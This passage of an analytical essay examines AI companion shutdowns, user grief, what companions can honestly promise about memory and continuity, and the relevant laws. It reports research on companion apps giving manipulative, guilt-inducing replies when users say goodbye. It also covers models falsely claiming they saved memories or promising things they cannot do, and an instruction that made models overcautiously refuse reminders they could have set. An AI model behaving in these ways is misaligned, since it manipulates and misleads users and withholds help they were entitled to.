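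Banks could not rule out that the Soulmate users who grieved most were already unwell, and this is the hardest question to answer after a shutdown. If depressed people are more likely both to become attached and to write despairing posts, some of the apparent damage from the shutdown was there before. But the same event may also hurt a vulnerable user more, so earlier illness wouldn't show that the shutdown was harmless. Separating earlier illness from the harm caused by the shutdown requires measurements from before the loss. When a company announces a closing date, researchers who move as fast as Banks did can at least take measurements before access ends. Users of a similar service that isn't closing could serve as a comparison group.

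### The case that users were wronged

Grief alone doesn't prove a wrong, because people grieve for deaths that nobody caused. The argument that a company wronged its users has to start from what it did. It invited people into a relationship, earned money from their attachment, kept control of everything the relationship depended on, and then changed or ended it with little thought for them. The grief shows how much users had at stake. On this view, a company that encourages people to rely on a companion owes them some care when it withdraws it, regardless of whether the companion felt anything or a human friend would have been better.

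Several findings support the claim that users lose something of value. Companions relieve loneliness at least briefly, and the Replika users De Freitas and colleagues surveyed expected to mourn theirs. Andrea lost a friendship that suited her in ways human company often didn't. The argument is strongest against companies that advertised lasting companionship, as Replika did. It was weaker against OpenAI, which sold a general assistant, at least until Altman promised GPT-4o's users plenty of notice.

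*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) goes further but overstates the case when it argues that these separations have no equivalent in nature because they are abrupt, absolute, unannounced and hit every user at once. Soulmate, Embodied, Character.AI, ByteDance and Alibaba all gave some warning, and so did OpenAI the second time. Losing a companion at the same time as thousands of others can even help, as it did when Soulmate's users met on Zoom.

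The main problem with the argument is that it leaves unclear what the company should have done. A company can't run servers forever without money, and it shouldn't leave a danger to children in place once it finds one. So the argument gives much stronger support for a duty to warn and help users than for a duty to keep every companion running.

### The case that the attachment was the harm

Someone can accept that the grief is real and still think the relationship was the problem. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Monti et al. (2026) ask what may be misleading about expecting a caring relationship with something "that is unable to care". The most persuasive version of the worry is that a companion comforts people just enough to stop them looking for anyone else, so they lose friends over the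 years even though they feel better every evening. On this view, the grief when the relationship ends shows how dependent they had become, and a later ending would have hurt more.

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives this view its best support. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment of the chatbot declined, which the researchers read as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the increase was one in 11. Zhang and colleagues' finding that heavy use is linked to less time with other people also supports this view.

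But neither study shows that people are better off once the companion is gone, as they would have to be for the ending to be protective. If the attachment was the harm, former users should eventually see more of other people and feel better than they did before the ending, whereas if the companion was a real support, they should stay worse off until they find another. A follow-up after six months could help show which is true. So far there are only scattered accounts, and they conflict. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe some users who turned back to other people after a disruption and others whose grief stayed unresolved.

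The strength of someone's grief also can't show whether the loss or the attachment was the harm. A widow's grief, for example, isn't evidence that her marriage was bad for her. Kelly and colleagues distinguish grief at losing a meaningful connection from dependency, which means relying on the AI to cope day to day, and from addiction-like use, which involves preoccupation and loss of control. A person can have any of these without the others.

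### The case that the manner of ending decides how much harm is added

Both views can be right about the same person, because an attachment can be harmful and ending it suddenly can do more harm. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a patient should never have started a drug may still reduce the dose gradually rather than stop it at once.

Kelly and colleagues compare the loss of an AI tool with the end of therapy. They cite a study in which counselling clients who had agreed on the ending felt prepared for it, while clients whose counsellor had imposed it were more often disappointed and worried. They also point out that a provider can plan a change carefully and still introduce it without warning users, as Luka may have done with Replika's filter.

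The more direct evidence is modest but mostly consistent. Do and colleagues' forum data, and the experiment they cite, suggest that practical help and a warning can each soften a loss. Users who chose the ending themselves seemed to cope better, with the reservations already given. But the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured rose most in the last week, when people knew the end was coming, so a warning may cause some of the pain to come earlier. Their study had no group that lost access without warning, and such a group might have fared worse.

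This is the best supported of the three positions, partly because it requires the fewest assumptions. A company can accept it without deciding whether attachment to an AI is good for people on the whole. It also allows for urgent cases. When a chatbot is encouraging a teenager to self-harm, the right way to end it is to stop it that day and make sure a person is there instead.

Its weakness is that it can be too lenient toward the company. A thoughtful farewell doesn't excuse having made someone dependent, and it doesn't replace a companion that was keeping someone well. Brandon Estrella, who said GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, needed another place to turn on a bad night more than he needed a thoughtful farewell.

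## What a companion can truthfully say about lasting, remembering and being there

A company will find it harder to end a companion gently if the companion has spent two years saying it will never leave. Whether such an assurance is true, or even a promise, depends on what kind of statement it is and who is making it.

### Promises, predictions and lines in a story

Philosophers often start from John Searle's account of promising in *Speech Acts* (1969). Someone who makes a promise commits to doing something the listener wants. To be sincere, they must intend to do it and believe they can. But an insincere promise still binds, because accepting an obligation is what makes the words a promise. So a company that prints an assurance it never meant to keep has still made a promise.

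A prediction needs evidence and creates no obligation. A weather forecaster who wrongly predicts sunshine has made a mistake but hasn't broken a promise. A line in a story needs no evidence, as long as everyone involved treats it as part of the story.

The claim that a companion will still be here next year is a promise if the company writes it into a contract, and a prediction if an accountant makes it after reading the company's books. It is just dialogue if the companion says it while playing a character in a role-play with the user.

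Most companions can't honestly even predict that they will last, because nobody has told them their provider's plans. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells someone a meeting is at 3 p.m. without access to a calendar. Asserting something implies that you are in a position to know it, and neither this model nor a companion that hasn't been told its provider's plans is in that position.

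### Whose promise it is

The persona is a character and the model only writes its words, so neither can keep a promise about the service. Only the company can commit to keeping the companion running.

The company is still responsible for much of what the persona says. It chose to sell a product that speaks in the first person, and it can test what that product tells people about the service. If a shop assistant promises a refund, the customer can reasonably take it as the shop's promise. But if a persona playing a vampire vows eternal love, nobody would mistake the vow for company policy. A useful test is whether a sensible user might act on the statement in real life, such as by paying for another year or not saving their chats.

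We can judge a promise by what the system can do, without arguing about what the model believes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to do something after the current reply that nothing in the system can carry out. "I'll remember that next time" is empty if the system has no memory, and so is "I'll remind you tomorrow" if it runs only when the user writes. A chatbot also can't promise that a human colleague will call back if it has no way to ask one. By the same reasoning, a companion can't promise on its own that the company will keep it going.

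But this check would miss many things companions say. Tang and colleagues don't count "feel free to ask anytime" as a commitment, and they separately report promises that depend on the user's next message, because the system will run again when the user writes. "I'm always here" closely resembles these statements. Moxie's settings also wouldn't have shown that an investor was about to pull out.

### Five common sentences

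"I will always be here" can mean at any hour of the day or for as long as the user wants. The first is roughly true of a service that rarely breaks down, and users value this. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) quotes a remark that a supportive chatbot is useful because mental health problems don't keep office hours. Nobody can guarantee the second. A companion could say, "You can write to me at any hour. I don't know how long this app will last, but I'm glad to talk now." Some users might doubt that a model can be glad, but "let's talk now" would work just as well.

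"I will remember this" is true only if the fact survives every step from saving to retrieval, but the model can generate that sentence even when the service has saved nothing. The service should therefore save the fact before the companion says it will remember. If the software has confirmed the save, the companion can say, "I'm so sorry about your father. I've saved a note not to bring up Father's Day, and you can check it in your memory list." Without that confirmation, a better answer is, "I might not have this next time. If I bring it up by mistake, please tell me again."

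"I will be here tomorrow" is usually a good prediction, because a service rarely closes on any given day. It is false if the provider has scheduled the service to close before then and nobody has told the companion, or if the user's subscription ends that night. "You should be able to reach me tomorrow" is accurate on an ordinary day. The companion should tell the user when it is the last day.

"I missed you" is a claim about the past, and it is true only if something in the system missed the user while they were away. A typical chatbot runs only when it receives a message, so nothing happened between conversations that could have counted as missing anyone. That is a problem whether or not machines can have feelings. "Welcome back. How did the exam go?" is kinder than it may look, because it uses a saved fact to show attention to the user's life without claiming that the companion experienced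 their absence.

To keep the promise "I won't change", the provider would have to freeze the model, the persona instructions and the filters. Few providers would agree to this, and it would also prevent them from fixing a dangerous fault. An honest companion could say, "The company may update me, and I might sound different afterwards. If that happens, it won't be because of anything you did." The last sentence matters because some users whose companions changed believed the companion had chosen to leave them.

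### An invented example with numbers

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between "tomorrow" and "always". Suppose that each year a company has a 0.9 chance of surviving, a 0.7 chance of keeping the same model, and a 0.8 chance of leaving the persona's rules unchanged. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold for a year is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. If the chances stay the same every year, the chance that all three hold for three years is 0.504³, or about 0.13.

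| What has to last | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Same model | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Same persona rules | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| All of them | 0.50 | 0.13 |

A user who only wants the company to be there in three years has fairly good odds. A user who wants the same character has about one chance in eight, even though each yearly figure looks reasonable on its own. If the company could guarantee the model, that chance would rise to 0.37, so in this example the model is the most useful thing to guarantee.

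Under the same assumptions, the chance that nothing changes over a single day is about 99.8%, which is high enough for a companion to say "you should be able to reach me tomorrow". But that figure averages over days with and without warning signs, so it no longer applies once the company has announced a shutdown for tomorrow.

The weakest assumption is that the changes are independent. A company short of money might switch to a cheaper model and rewrite its personas in the same year. When changes tend to happen together, more years pass without any. With the same yearly chance of each change, the chance of a year with no change could be as high as 0.7, if the other changes happened only in years when the model also changed. It could be as low as 0.4 if no two changes ever happened in the same year. Even at 0.7 a year, the chance of no change over three years is only 0.34, which is a poor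 basis for a promise.

### What companion apps say when a user leaves

A companion's promise to stay is hard to square with how many companions respond when the user wants to leave. The best evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025). The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After GPT-4o had exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted them.

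| App | Replies the researchers judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% covers only the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, would lower it to 31%. The summary also refers to "1,200 real farewells", although the farewells came from the researchers and only the apps' replies were real.

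About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and about 13% described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

These results show what the apps produced, but not whether the companies planned it. The researchers write that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, a claim their audit can't support. On Character.AI, for instance, they talked to popular characters, many of them written by users, so a possessive reply might come from a character's author or from the way the model tends to respond. Flourish shows that an app can avoid such replies altogether. It was also the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras.

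To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered the goodbye in one of six ways, and people could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After a friendly goodbye that wished them a peaceful day, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent another 0.23 messages. When Jessie hinted that she had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, nearly 16 times as many, although the paper's summary gives the increase as up to 14 times. After the plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds.

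The hint kept people talking mainly by making them curious, while the other replies drew extra messages partly by making people angry. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. Many people were also being polite. Of those who wrote back after Jessie's plea, 54% answered courteously, and one participant kept reassuring the chatbot after saying they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges. On average, they rated their likelihood of giving up the app at 70 out of 100 after the plea and 46 after a neutral reply, but the hint made no significant difference. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to drop the clingy pleas and keep the teasing hints.

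The participants had only just met Jessie, so the experiments can't show how someone who has had a companion for two years would react. Guilt explained none of the extra time in the study, but it could matter much more in a long relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle.

A companion that pleads with the user to stay also misleads them about who is at risk. It implies that leaving would hurt it, but the company can end the companion with a week's notice, and the user will be the one who grieves. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that companions let conversations end naturally and never imply that they have needs the user is responsible for meeting.

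### How general assistants respond to attachment

General assistants can also promise continuity, even when nobody has instructed them to play a partner. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a test of 368 messages, based on 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT. The researchers identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three language models write messages that a user might send. Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply to these messages for traits that encourage companionship, such as human-like feelings, and traits that set limits, such as suggesting other people to talk to.

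All four models tested in mid-2025 encouraged companionship more than they set limits. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, OpenAI's o3-mini answered in part, "I'm here anytime you need", and also said the user deserved support from the people around them. The excerpt the researchers printed from Claude's reply encouraged the user to look after their human relationships and made no similar promise of availability.

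Kaffee and colleagues found that Claude and Gemma-3 set few limits in reply to vulnerable users, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more. These results only partly support their conclusion that models set fewer limits just when users are most vulnerable. When users said that the chatbot was growing or learning, all four models explained their technical limits. The models could evidently correct a false belief about how they work, so there is no obvious technical reason they couldn't also correct one about how long they will be available.

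The test scores how a reply handles attachment, not whether its claims are true, so a model could score well while promising to remember something it will lose. A single model also did the rating. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used the same labels with a panel of three models, and all three disagreed in only about 1.6% of judgements. That suggests models can apply the labels fairly consistently, though people might apply them differently.

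Tang and colleagues have better evidence on whether AI promises are true. They sent four small open-weight models 293 requests, such as to set a reminder or remember something for next time. When the models were used as a general assistant, with no tools and no information about their own set-up, 46% of replies promised something impossible or claimed to have done something that hadn't happened. For requests to remember something, the figure was 82%, averaged over a general assistant and a customer service agent.

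In about 10% of replies, models given a working memory tool still said they had saved something when they hadn't used the tool. The automatic checker flagged some harmless replies, but after the researchers allowed for all such errors, at least 31% of replies without tools still failed.

Newer and larger models seem to do much better. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4% of replies without tools and never falsely claimed to have done something, though it also judged the replies, including its own. None of these tests used a companion persona, which could lead even a good model to say "of course I'll remember".

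When the researchers told the small models plainly that they ran only when the user wrote and had no memory of past conversations, failures without tools fell from 46% to 25%. A stricter instruction, never to promise what no tool could do, reduced them further, to about 5%. But when a scheduling tool was available, the stricter instruction also made the models refuse to set reminders they could have set. A companion might become overcautious in the same way and deny having a memory it has.

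### The laboratories' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including a chain of command that settles whose instructions come first when they conflict. OpenAI says the document is consistent with its intentions but that its models in use don't yet fully follow it. The published rules are therefore partly goals, and a user can't conclude from reading one that their companion will obey it.

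Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians helped it define unhealthy attachment. This training should make the model less likely to tell someone that they need nobody else. But it may not stop the model from saying that it will always be there, because a person can hear that and still have plenty of friends. Continuity would need a separate rule, which could require the model to give a closing date if it has one and otherwise to say that it doesn't know.

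### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists, even after it retires them. It also promises to interview each model before retirement and keep the record. Its reasons include research, safety, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and the loss to users who value a particular model.

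This promise does well on Searle's conditions. The company is speaking for itself, it can store the files, and it calls the step "small and low-cost", so it has little reason to break its word. It also says how long the promise lasts, but the end point could be clearer, because a merger or bankruptcy sale might leave people arguing about whether Anthropic still existed as a company. The document names no penalty for breaking the promise, and users have no obvious way to check that the files are still there.

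The promise doesn't cover what most companion users want, which is to keep talking to the model. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number it serves. Even an old model with only a few thousand devoted users needs computers and maintenance. The company says it is exploring ways to keep selected models available after retirement, and it writes in *Model deprecations* that it "hopes to make past models publicly available again" at some point. It deserves credit for not presenting either of these as a promise.

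Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, its first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi had welcomed Anthropic's model deprecation commitments as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories, but said much remained to be done, especially on access.

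Stored weights aren't enough to bring a companion back. If a man's companion runs on a Claude model that Anthropic stops serving, Anthropic still has the weights, but he can't download them. To talk to the same character again, he would need someone to run the model and give him access. He would also need the persona instructions and the memories, which the commitment doesn't cover. If he had deleted his account in the meantime, the restored model might have the old manner but no memories of him.

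Keeping the weights is still worthwhile because nobody can bring a model back without them. His companion could honestly say, "Anthropic has promised to keep this model's files, but that doesn't mean you'll be able to talk to me."

### Users know it's fiction

A company might object that all this takes companions too literally. Users know they are talking to software, as the most distressed Soulmate users told Banks, and no one holds a novelist to a character's promises. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites Friend and Goffin's "chatbot-fictionalism", the view that users take part in the relationship as a kind of make-believe. Friend and Goffin argue that apps like Wysa, a mental health chatbot, encourage people to play along with slogans such as "a companion that is always there for you".

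Much of the objection is right. A user who has asked for a jealous pirate captain doesn't need a disclaimer every time he swears to follow her to the ends of the earth. She would lose much of the pleasure if the companion kept breaking character, and adults are entitled to enjoy fiction.

But a user can know that a character is invented and still not know whether the app will close. Similarly, a reader who knows that a novel's heroine doesn't exist can still be misled if the publisher says the book will never go out of print. The slogan that Friend and Goffin discuss is advertising, so that claim comes from the company. Other claims come from the character but concern the real service, as when a Character.AI chatbot told a user that it wouldn't share their conversations without permission.

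Users also move in and out of the story without announcing it. Someone who asks their companion, "Will you still be here if I stop paying?" is asking a real question about billing. The companion can answer in the captain's voice as long as the facts are right. When it is unclear whether a user is playing or asking, the companion should treat a question about money, safety, privacy or a closing date as real. This may spoil a scene if the user was playing, but that is much less harmful than a user deciding not to save two years of chats because the companion treated a real question as play.

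### Whether honesty would hurt lonely people

A more serious objection is that the truth could be cruel. Hearing that the company could go bankrupt may not help someone who opens the app at three in the morning because they can't bear to be alone. For some people, "I'll always be here" might be what gets them through the night.

We have only indirect evidence of how it affects a lonely person to hear now and then that their companion might not last. Kirk and colleagues' participants grew sadder as the end approached, while a warning softened the loss in an experiment that Do and colleagues cite. Both studies concern an ending that was about to happen.

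Honesty doesn't require a companion to keep reminding users that it might disappear. Washington State will require companion chatbots to tell users every three hours that they are not human. A similar timed notice about disappearing would probably upset people without telling them anything they could use. Not raising a subject is very different from saying something false about it, so a companion can comfort someone for a whole night without mentioning its future.

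A companion should bring up the possibility that it will change or disappear, without being asked, when the provider has set a date or when the user is about to rely on it in a way that is hard to undo. If a woman writes that she is going to stop seeing her therapist because her companion will always be there, kindness requires the companion to tell her that it might not be.

A companion can also comfort people by telling them things that are true. If someone asks at three in the morning whether it will leave, it could answer, "I can't promise how long I'll be available. I can talk with you now, and I'd like to help you think of someone you could call tomorrow." If the person is in danger, the companion should also direct them to a crisis line. Falsely promising to stay might feel better for an evening, but it would leave the most isolated users least prepared for a shutdown.

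### Misleading claims and the law

In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Luka, Replika's owner. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) says the complaint accuses Luka of deceptive marketing and design aimed at vulnerable people. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the groups, said Replika promised users "an always-available, professional girlfriend and therapist". The quoted words are Billen's, not Replika's, and the complaint doesn't establish that Luka broke the law.

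The Commission generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. Replika's slogan "Always here to listen and talk" would be a difficult case, because Luka could say that "always" means day and night, which is how many users would understand it and is mostly true. A claim that a companion "remembers everything" is easier to test, because someone can tell it a fact and check later whether it remembers. The law may therefore give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a vague promise comforts people and is hard to disprove.

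New state laws deal with companions more directly. Twelve states had passed them by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete their account. Jessie's plea not to leave would be a clear example. This protection applies only when the company knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors, so an adult could still hear the same plea.

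Oregon has a similar rule for minors from the same date. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that it also covers attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. Companies must also try to prevent a companion from materially misrepresenting its identity or capabilities, even when the user asks directly. If a 15-year-old asks whether a companion will remember something next week, a false "yes" could well break this rule, because memory is a capability. It is less clear whether a false "yes" about still existing next year would break it, because that depends on the company's decisions. People who suffer a loss can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Gluck lists no comparable limits on manipulative engagement in California's law.

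Most of these rules would probably allow a companion to say "I missed you" when a user returns, because the rules on simulated loneliness concern users who are leaving. But Washington restricts messages that prompt a minor to come back for companionship, so the same words in a phone notification could be a problem there. Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a draft for legislators, goes further and includes any claim to have emotions or desires in its list of restricted features for chatbots used by minors.

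Much will depend on what regulators accept as reasonable measures. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 that would take into account whether a company had tested and monitored its chatbot, fixed problems and kept records. Tobey and colleagues think other states may look to the final rules. A company could meet part of that standard by repeating the Harvard audit on its own product, sending a few hundred goodbyes and reading the replies. Adding questions such as "Will you still be here next year?" would cost almost nothing extra, although the rules that protect minors from a companion's pleas don't specifically require the company to check what its chatbot tells adults.

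## Notice, export and other arrangements that would make a promise keepable

An AI companion can't honestly say more about its future than its provider has decided, and most of the providers described so far had decided very little.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided, and why | Notice | What users could save | Could the companion move? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023: erotic roleplay removed | Luka; the reason is disputed | None | Chats stayed in the app | Only by rebuilding it | Yes, in March, for older accounts |
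| Soulmate, 2023: app closed | Its owner, apparently for business reasons | About 7 days | Text copied by hand | Only by rebuilding it | No |
| Moxie, 2024: servers closed | Embodied, which ran out of money | About 8 weeks, but no date | The robot, if updated in time | To a home computer, without its memories | Partly, by a new company |
| GPT-4o, August 2025: model removed | OpenAI, to simplify its menu | None | Chats and memories stayed | Text only | Yes, within days, for paying users |
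| Dot, 2025: app closed | Its founders, who wanted different things | 30 days | A data download | Only by rebuilding it | No |
| Character.AI, 2025: open-ended chat ended for under-18s | The company, under legal pressure | Up to 27 days | Unclear | Only by rebuilding it | No |
| GPT-4o, February 2026: model retired | OpenAI, citing low use and newer models | 15 days | Chats and memories stayed | Text only | No |
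| Qwen, 2026: companions removed | Alibaba; its notice cited an upgrade and maintenance | 6 days | Copies made before the shutdown | Only by rebuilding it | No |
| Doubao, 2026: companions removed | ByteDance; its notice cited product adjustments | 12 days | Screenshots or text, until 15 October | Only by rebuilding it | No |
| Character.AI, 2026: platform sold | The bankrupt company and a court | About 80 days from filing to planned completion | A data download | Adults' companions go to the buyer | Not final in early December |

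Users had no vote in any of these decisions, and none could take the model with them. Text usually survived, at least for people who saved it in time.

A company's size had little to do with how much notice it gave. Dot's small team gave 30 days, while Alibaba gave six. None of these companies is known to have promised a specific notice period in advance, and Altman's "plenty of notice" came closest.

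The two changes made without notice, by Luka and OpenAI, are the only two that the companies themselves undid. Both companies still had the old version and customers to lose, so a protest could work. A company that is closing has no reason to listen and no money to act, so its users depend on whatever it arranged beforehand.

### Notice and read-only access

A fixed notice period protects every layer of a companion, but only temporarily, and the company has to pay to run the service throughout. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so 90 days' notice would have added about $25 million in losses, roughly the cash price of the platform at auction. A notice period is more expensive for a failing company, whose users need it most, than for a healthy one.

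In *An Update on Character.ai*, Character.AI told paying users that if paid features were affected, "we intend to notify subscribers in advance." This is an intention rather than a commitment, and it excludes users with free accounts and sets no notice period.

Even a short notice period lets people choose how the relationship ends. Some Soulmate users withdrew from their companions early, while others explained to them what was coming, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr's account of Banks's study. Some planned a final scene in which user and companion sat on a sofa holding hands until the servers shut down. Such endings resemble the clear, user-led closings that the MIT researchers recommend.

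A read-only period begins once the companion has stopped answering. It costs much less than keeping the companion running, because the company stores text but no longer generates replies. It protects only the chat log and any settings the user can still see. Doubao's users had three months of read-only access, according to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026).

Qwen's users apparently had no read-only period, since access ended at the shutdown under the notices described in National Business Daily's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026). Such a period would have helped anyone who didn't open the app that week. It can't help someone who wants the companion to describe itself so they can recreate it elsewhere, because by then the companion no longer replies.

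### Export and portable personas

Export lets users keep the chat log and, if the company includes it, the memory store. It takes some engineering, though Dot's example suggests that a small company can do it. A useful export would be a single machine-readable file with dates, saved memories and the persona instructions, including those the company wrote. Companies may regard those instructions as trade secrets, but they could still release the character description and withhold the safety rules.

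An ifanr article points out that a log records what a character said but can't preserve how it would answer next time. It lists what changes between platforms: the base model, the hidden instructions, how memories are selected, the safety rules, the randomness of replies, the voice and the interface.

A portable persona format would help with some of that list. If companion apps agreed on a file with fields for backstory, sample dialogue, dated memories, and voice and randomness settings, a user could load a character in a minute instead of spending a weekend rewriting prompts. The new app would still supply its own model, and Kang and colleagues found that different models with the same persona and record sometimes made significantly different decisions. So the format would preserve the persona and the memories, but only part of the character's manner.

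The main drawback is that companies would have to cooperate. A company with a small app would gladly accept users from a large one, but the large app's owner gains little by making it easy to leave. ByteDance didn't even provide such a transfer between two apps it owned.

### Older models and software the user can run

Letting users stay on an older model protects the companion's manner, which export can't do, but it is expensive. ifanr observes that the users who love a companion most may cost the most to serve, because they have longer conversations, send more requests and build up more complicated memories. The people who would choose an old model for companionship are probably among them.

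The choice to keep an older model can also be worth less than it seems. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it didn't say how long the model would stay, and it later routed some conversations to other models. A promise to keep it until at least 30 June, for example, would have been more useful, because users could have planned around the date and anyone could have checked whether the company kept its word.

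Software that users run themselves could remove the need for a company, but only if it includes the model. OpenMoxie replaced Embodied's servers but still sent conversations through OpenAI. If the model's weights were on a home computer, the user could keep every technical layer for as long as the hardware lasted. But the user would need a suitable computer and the skill to maintain it, and the developer would give up control of the model, including the ability to correct it later.

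A tenant with a ten-year lease has rented a good deal of continuity, and companion users could do the same if providers committed to a fixed term. Users mostly have no such commitment now. *You can't rent continuity* (EshAlora, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on Character.AI's bankruptcy, goes too far in arguing that nobody can rent a companion's constancy.

### Money and code set aside for a closing, and refunds

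A company could pay for its own shutdown in advance by giving the money to a trustee. Suppose an app has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $60 a year, and it costs $40,000 a month to run and $2,000 a month to keep old chats readable. Thirty days of live service and 90 days of access to old chats would need a reserve of $46,000, or $4.60 per subscriber.

Refunds could cost more than five times as much as the closing itself. If subscribers joined evenly through the year and all paid annually, they would have about five months left on average when the app closed, and the company would owe them about $250,000. If they paid $5 a month instead, and the company stopped charging when it announced the closing, it would owe them almost nothing. A small company that wants to keep its promises should therefore be cautious about selling annual or "lifetime" plans.

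The trustee's money has to be legally separate from the company's. Otherwise creditors may have a claim on it in a bankruptcy, just when users need it.

A third party can also hold a companion's code. Business customers sometimes arrange this with software suppliers, so that they receive the code if the supplier fails. With such an arrangement, Moxie's families wouldn't have had to rely on former staff to write a replacement in the last weeks. But if a companion runs on a rented model, the code alone can't generate its replies. The deposit would also have to include the right to use a model, which the companion company may be unable to grant.

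A refund returns money for a service the user no longer gets, but it doesn't protect any layer of the companion. Embodied's customers, some of whom had just bought a $799 robot, would have welcomed the money. Users with free accounts would get nothing, however attached they were.

### When one protection creates another risk

A promise to keep an old model could keep a known danger in place, and GPT-4o's sycophancy is a good reason not to let any company make that promise unconditionally. But a broad safety exception would make the promise worthless, since a company could describe almost any change as a safety measure. A narrower exception would let the company stop a serious danger at once, but require it to explain the change publicly that day and leave the user's rights to downloads and refunds intact.

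Longer notice may also mean longer distress, because a user with six months' warning might spend that time dreading the date. Nobody has tested different lengths of notice on people losing a real AI companion. Until someone does, a month of live service followed by a longer read-only period seems a reasonable compromise. People would have time to say goodbye, and those who weren't ready to deal with the records could leave them until later.

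Portability creates a privacy problem, because the file that lets a companion move also records the user's private life. Someone whose app closes may upload two years of intimate conversations to the first replacement that accepts them, without checking who runs it. The file may also expose other people. The woman who modelled her Doubao companion on an ex-boyfriend had uploaded recordings of his voice, and he may never have agreed to that, let alone to a second company receiving them.

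The template contract that Rijo describes for Character.AI's assets shows that a company can be just as careless with the data in a sale. Export at least lets the user decide where the file goes. An app could make export safer by encrypting the download, letting the user leave out chosen conversations, and warning them before they upload the rest elsewhere.

### What European law already requires

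The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), the Digital Content Directive, already gives companion users in the EU several rights. Member states have had to apply it since January 2022. It covers paid services, and free ones if the company uses personal data for more than supplying the service and meeting its legal duties. It excludes digital services sold as part of a physical product, so a robot like Moxie would generally fall under other rules.

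Article 8 requires a service to have the qualities users can reasonably expect, and it names "continuity" among them. The company's public statements, including its advertising, help determine what is reasonable. A slogan such as "Always here" could therefore count against a company in a dispute, although its vagueness might again protect the company.

Article 19 deals with changes that go beyond keeping a continuing service in working order. The company may make one only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the user pays nothing extra, and the company explains it clearly. If the change harms the user's access or use in more than a minor way, the company must also do the following:

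- tell the user "reasonably in advance" what will change and when, in a form the user can keep, such as an email;
- let the user end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

This right to end the contract doesn't apply if the company lets the user keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. The company must tell the user about that option reasonably in advance. The exception gives companies a legal reason to offer older models.

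Suppose a German user pays $69.99 for a year of a companion that turns cold after six months. If the Directive applies and the change is more than minor, she can cancel and get back about $35 for the unused half, which the company must pay within 14 days under Article 18. That is a fair refund for a subscription, but it doesn't compensate her for losing the companion.

Once she ends the contract, Article 16 lets her retrieve content she provided or created, other than personal data, free of charge and in a "commonly used and machine-readable format". A backstory she wrote for a fictional character could qualify. The company can refuse if the content has no use outside its service, but a backstory can be used elsewhere. It is less clear whether she can retrieve the companion's replies, because the model wrote them.

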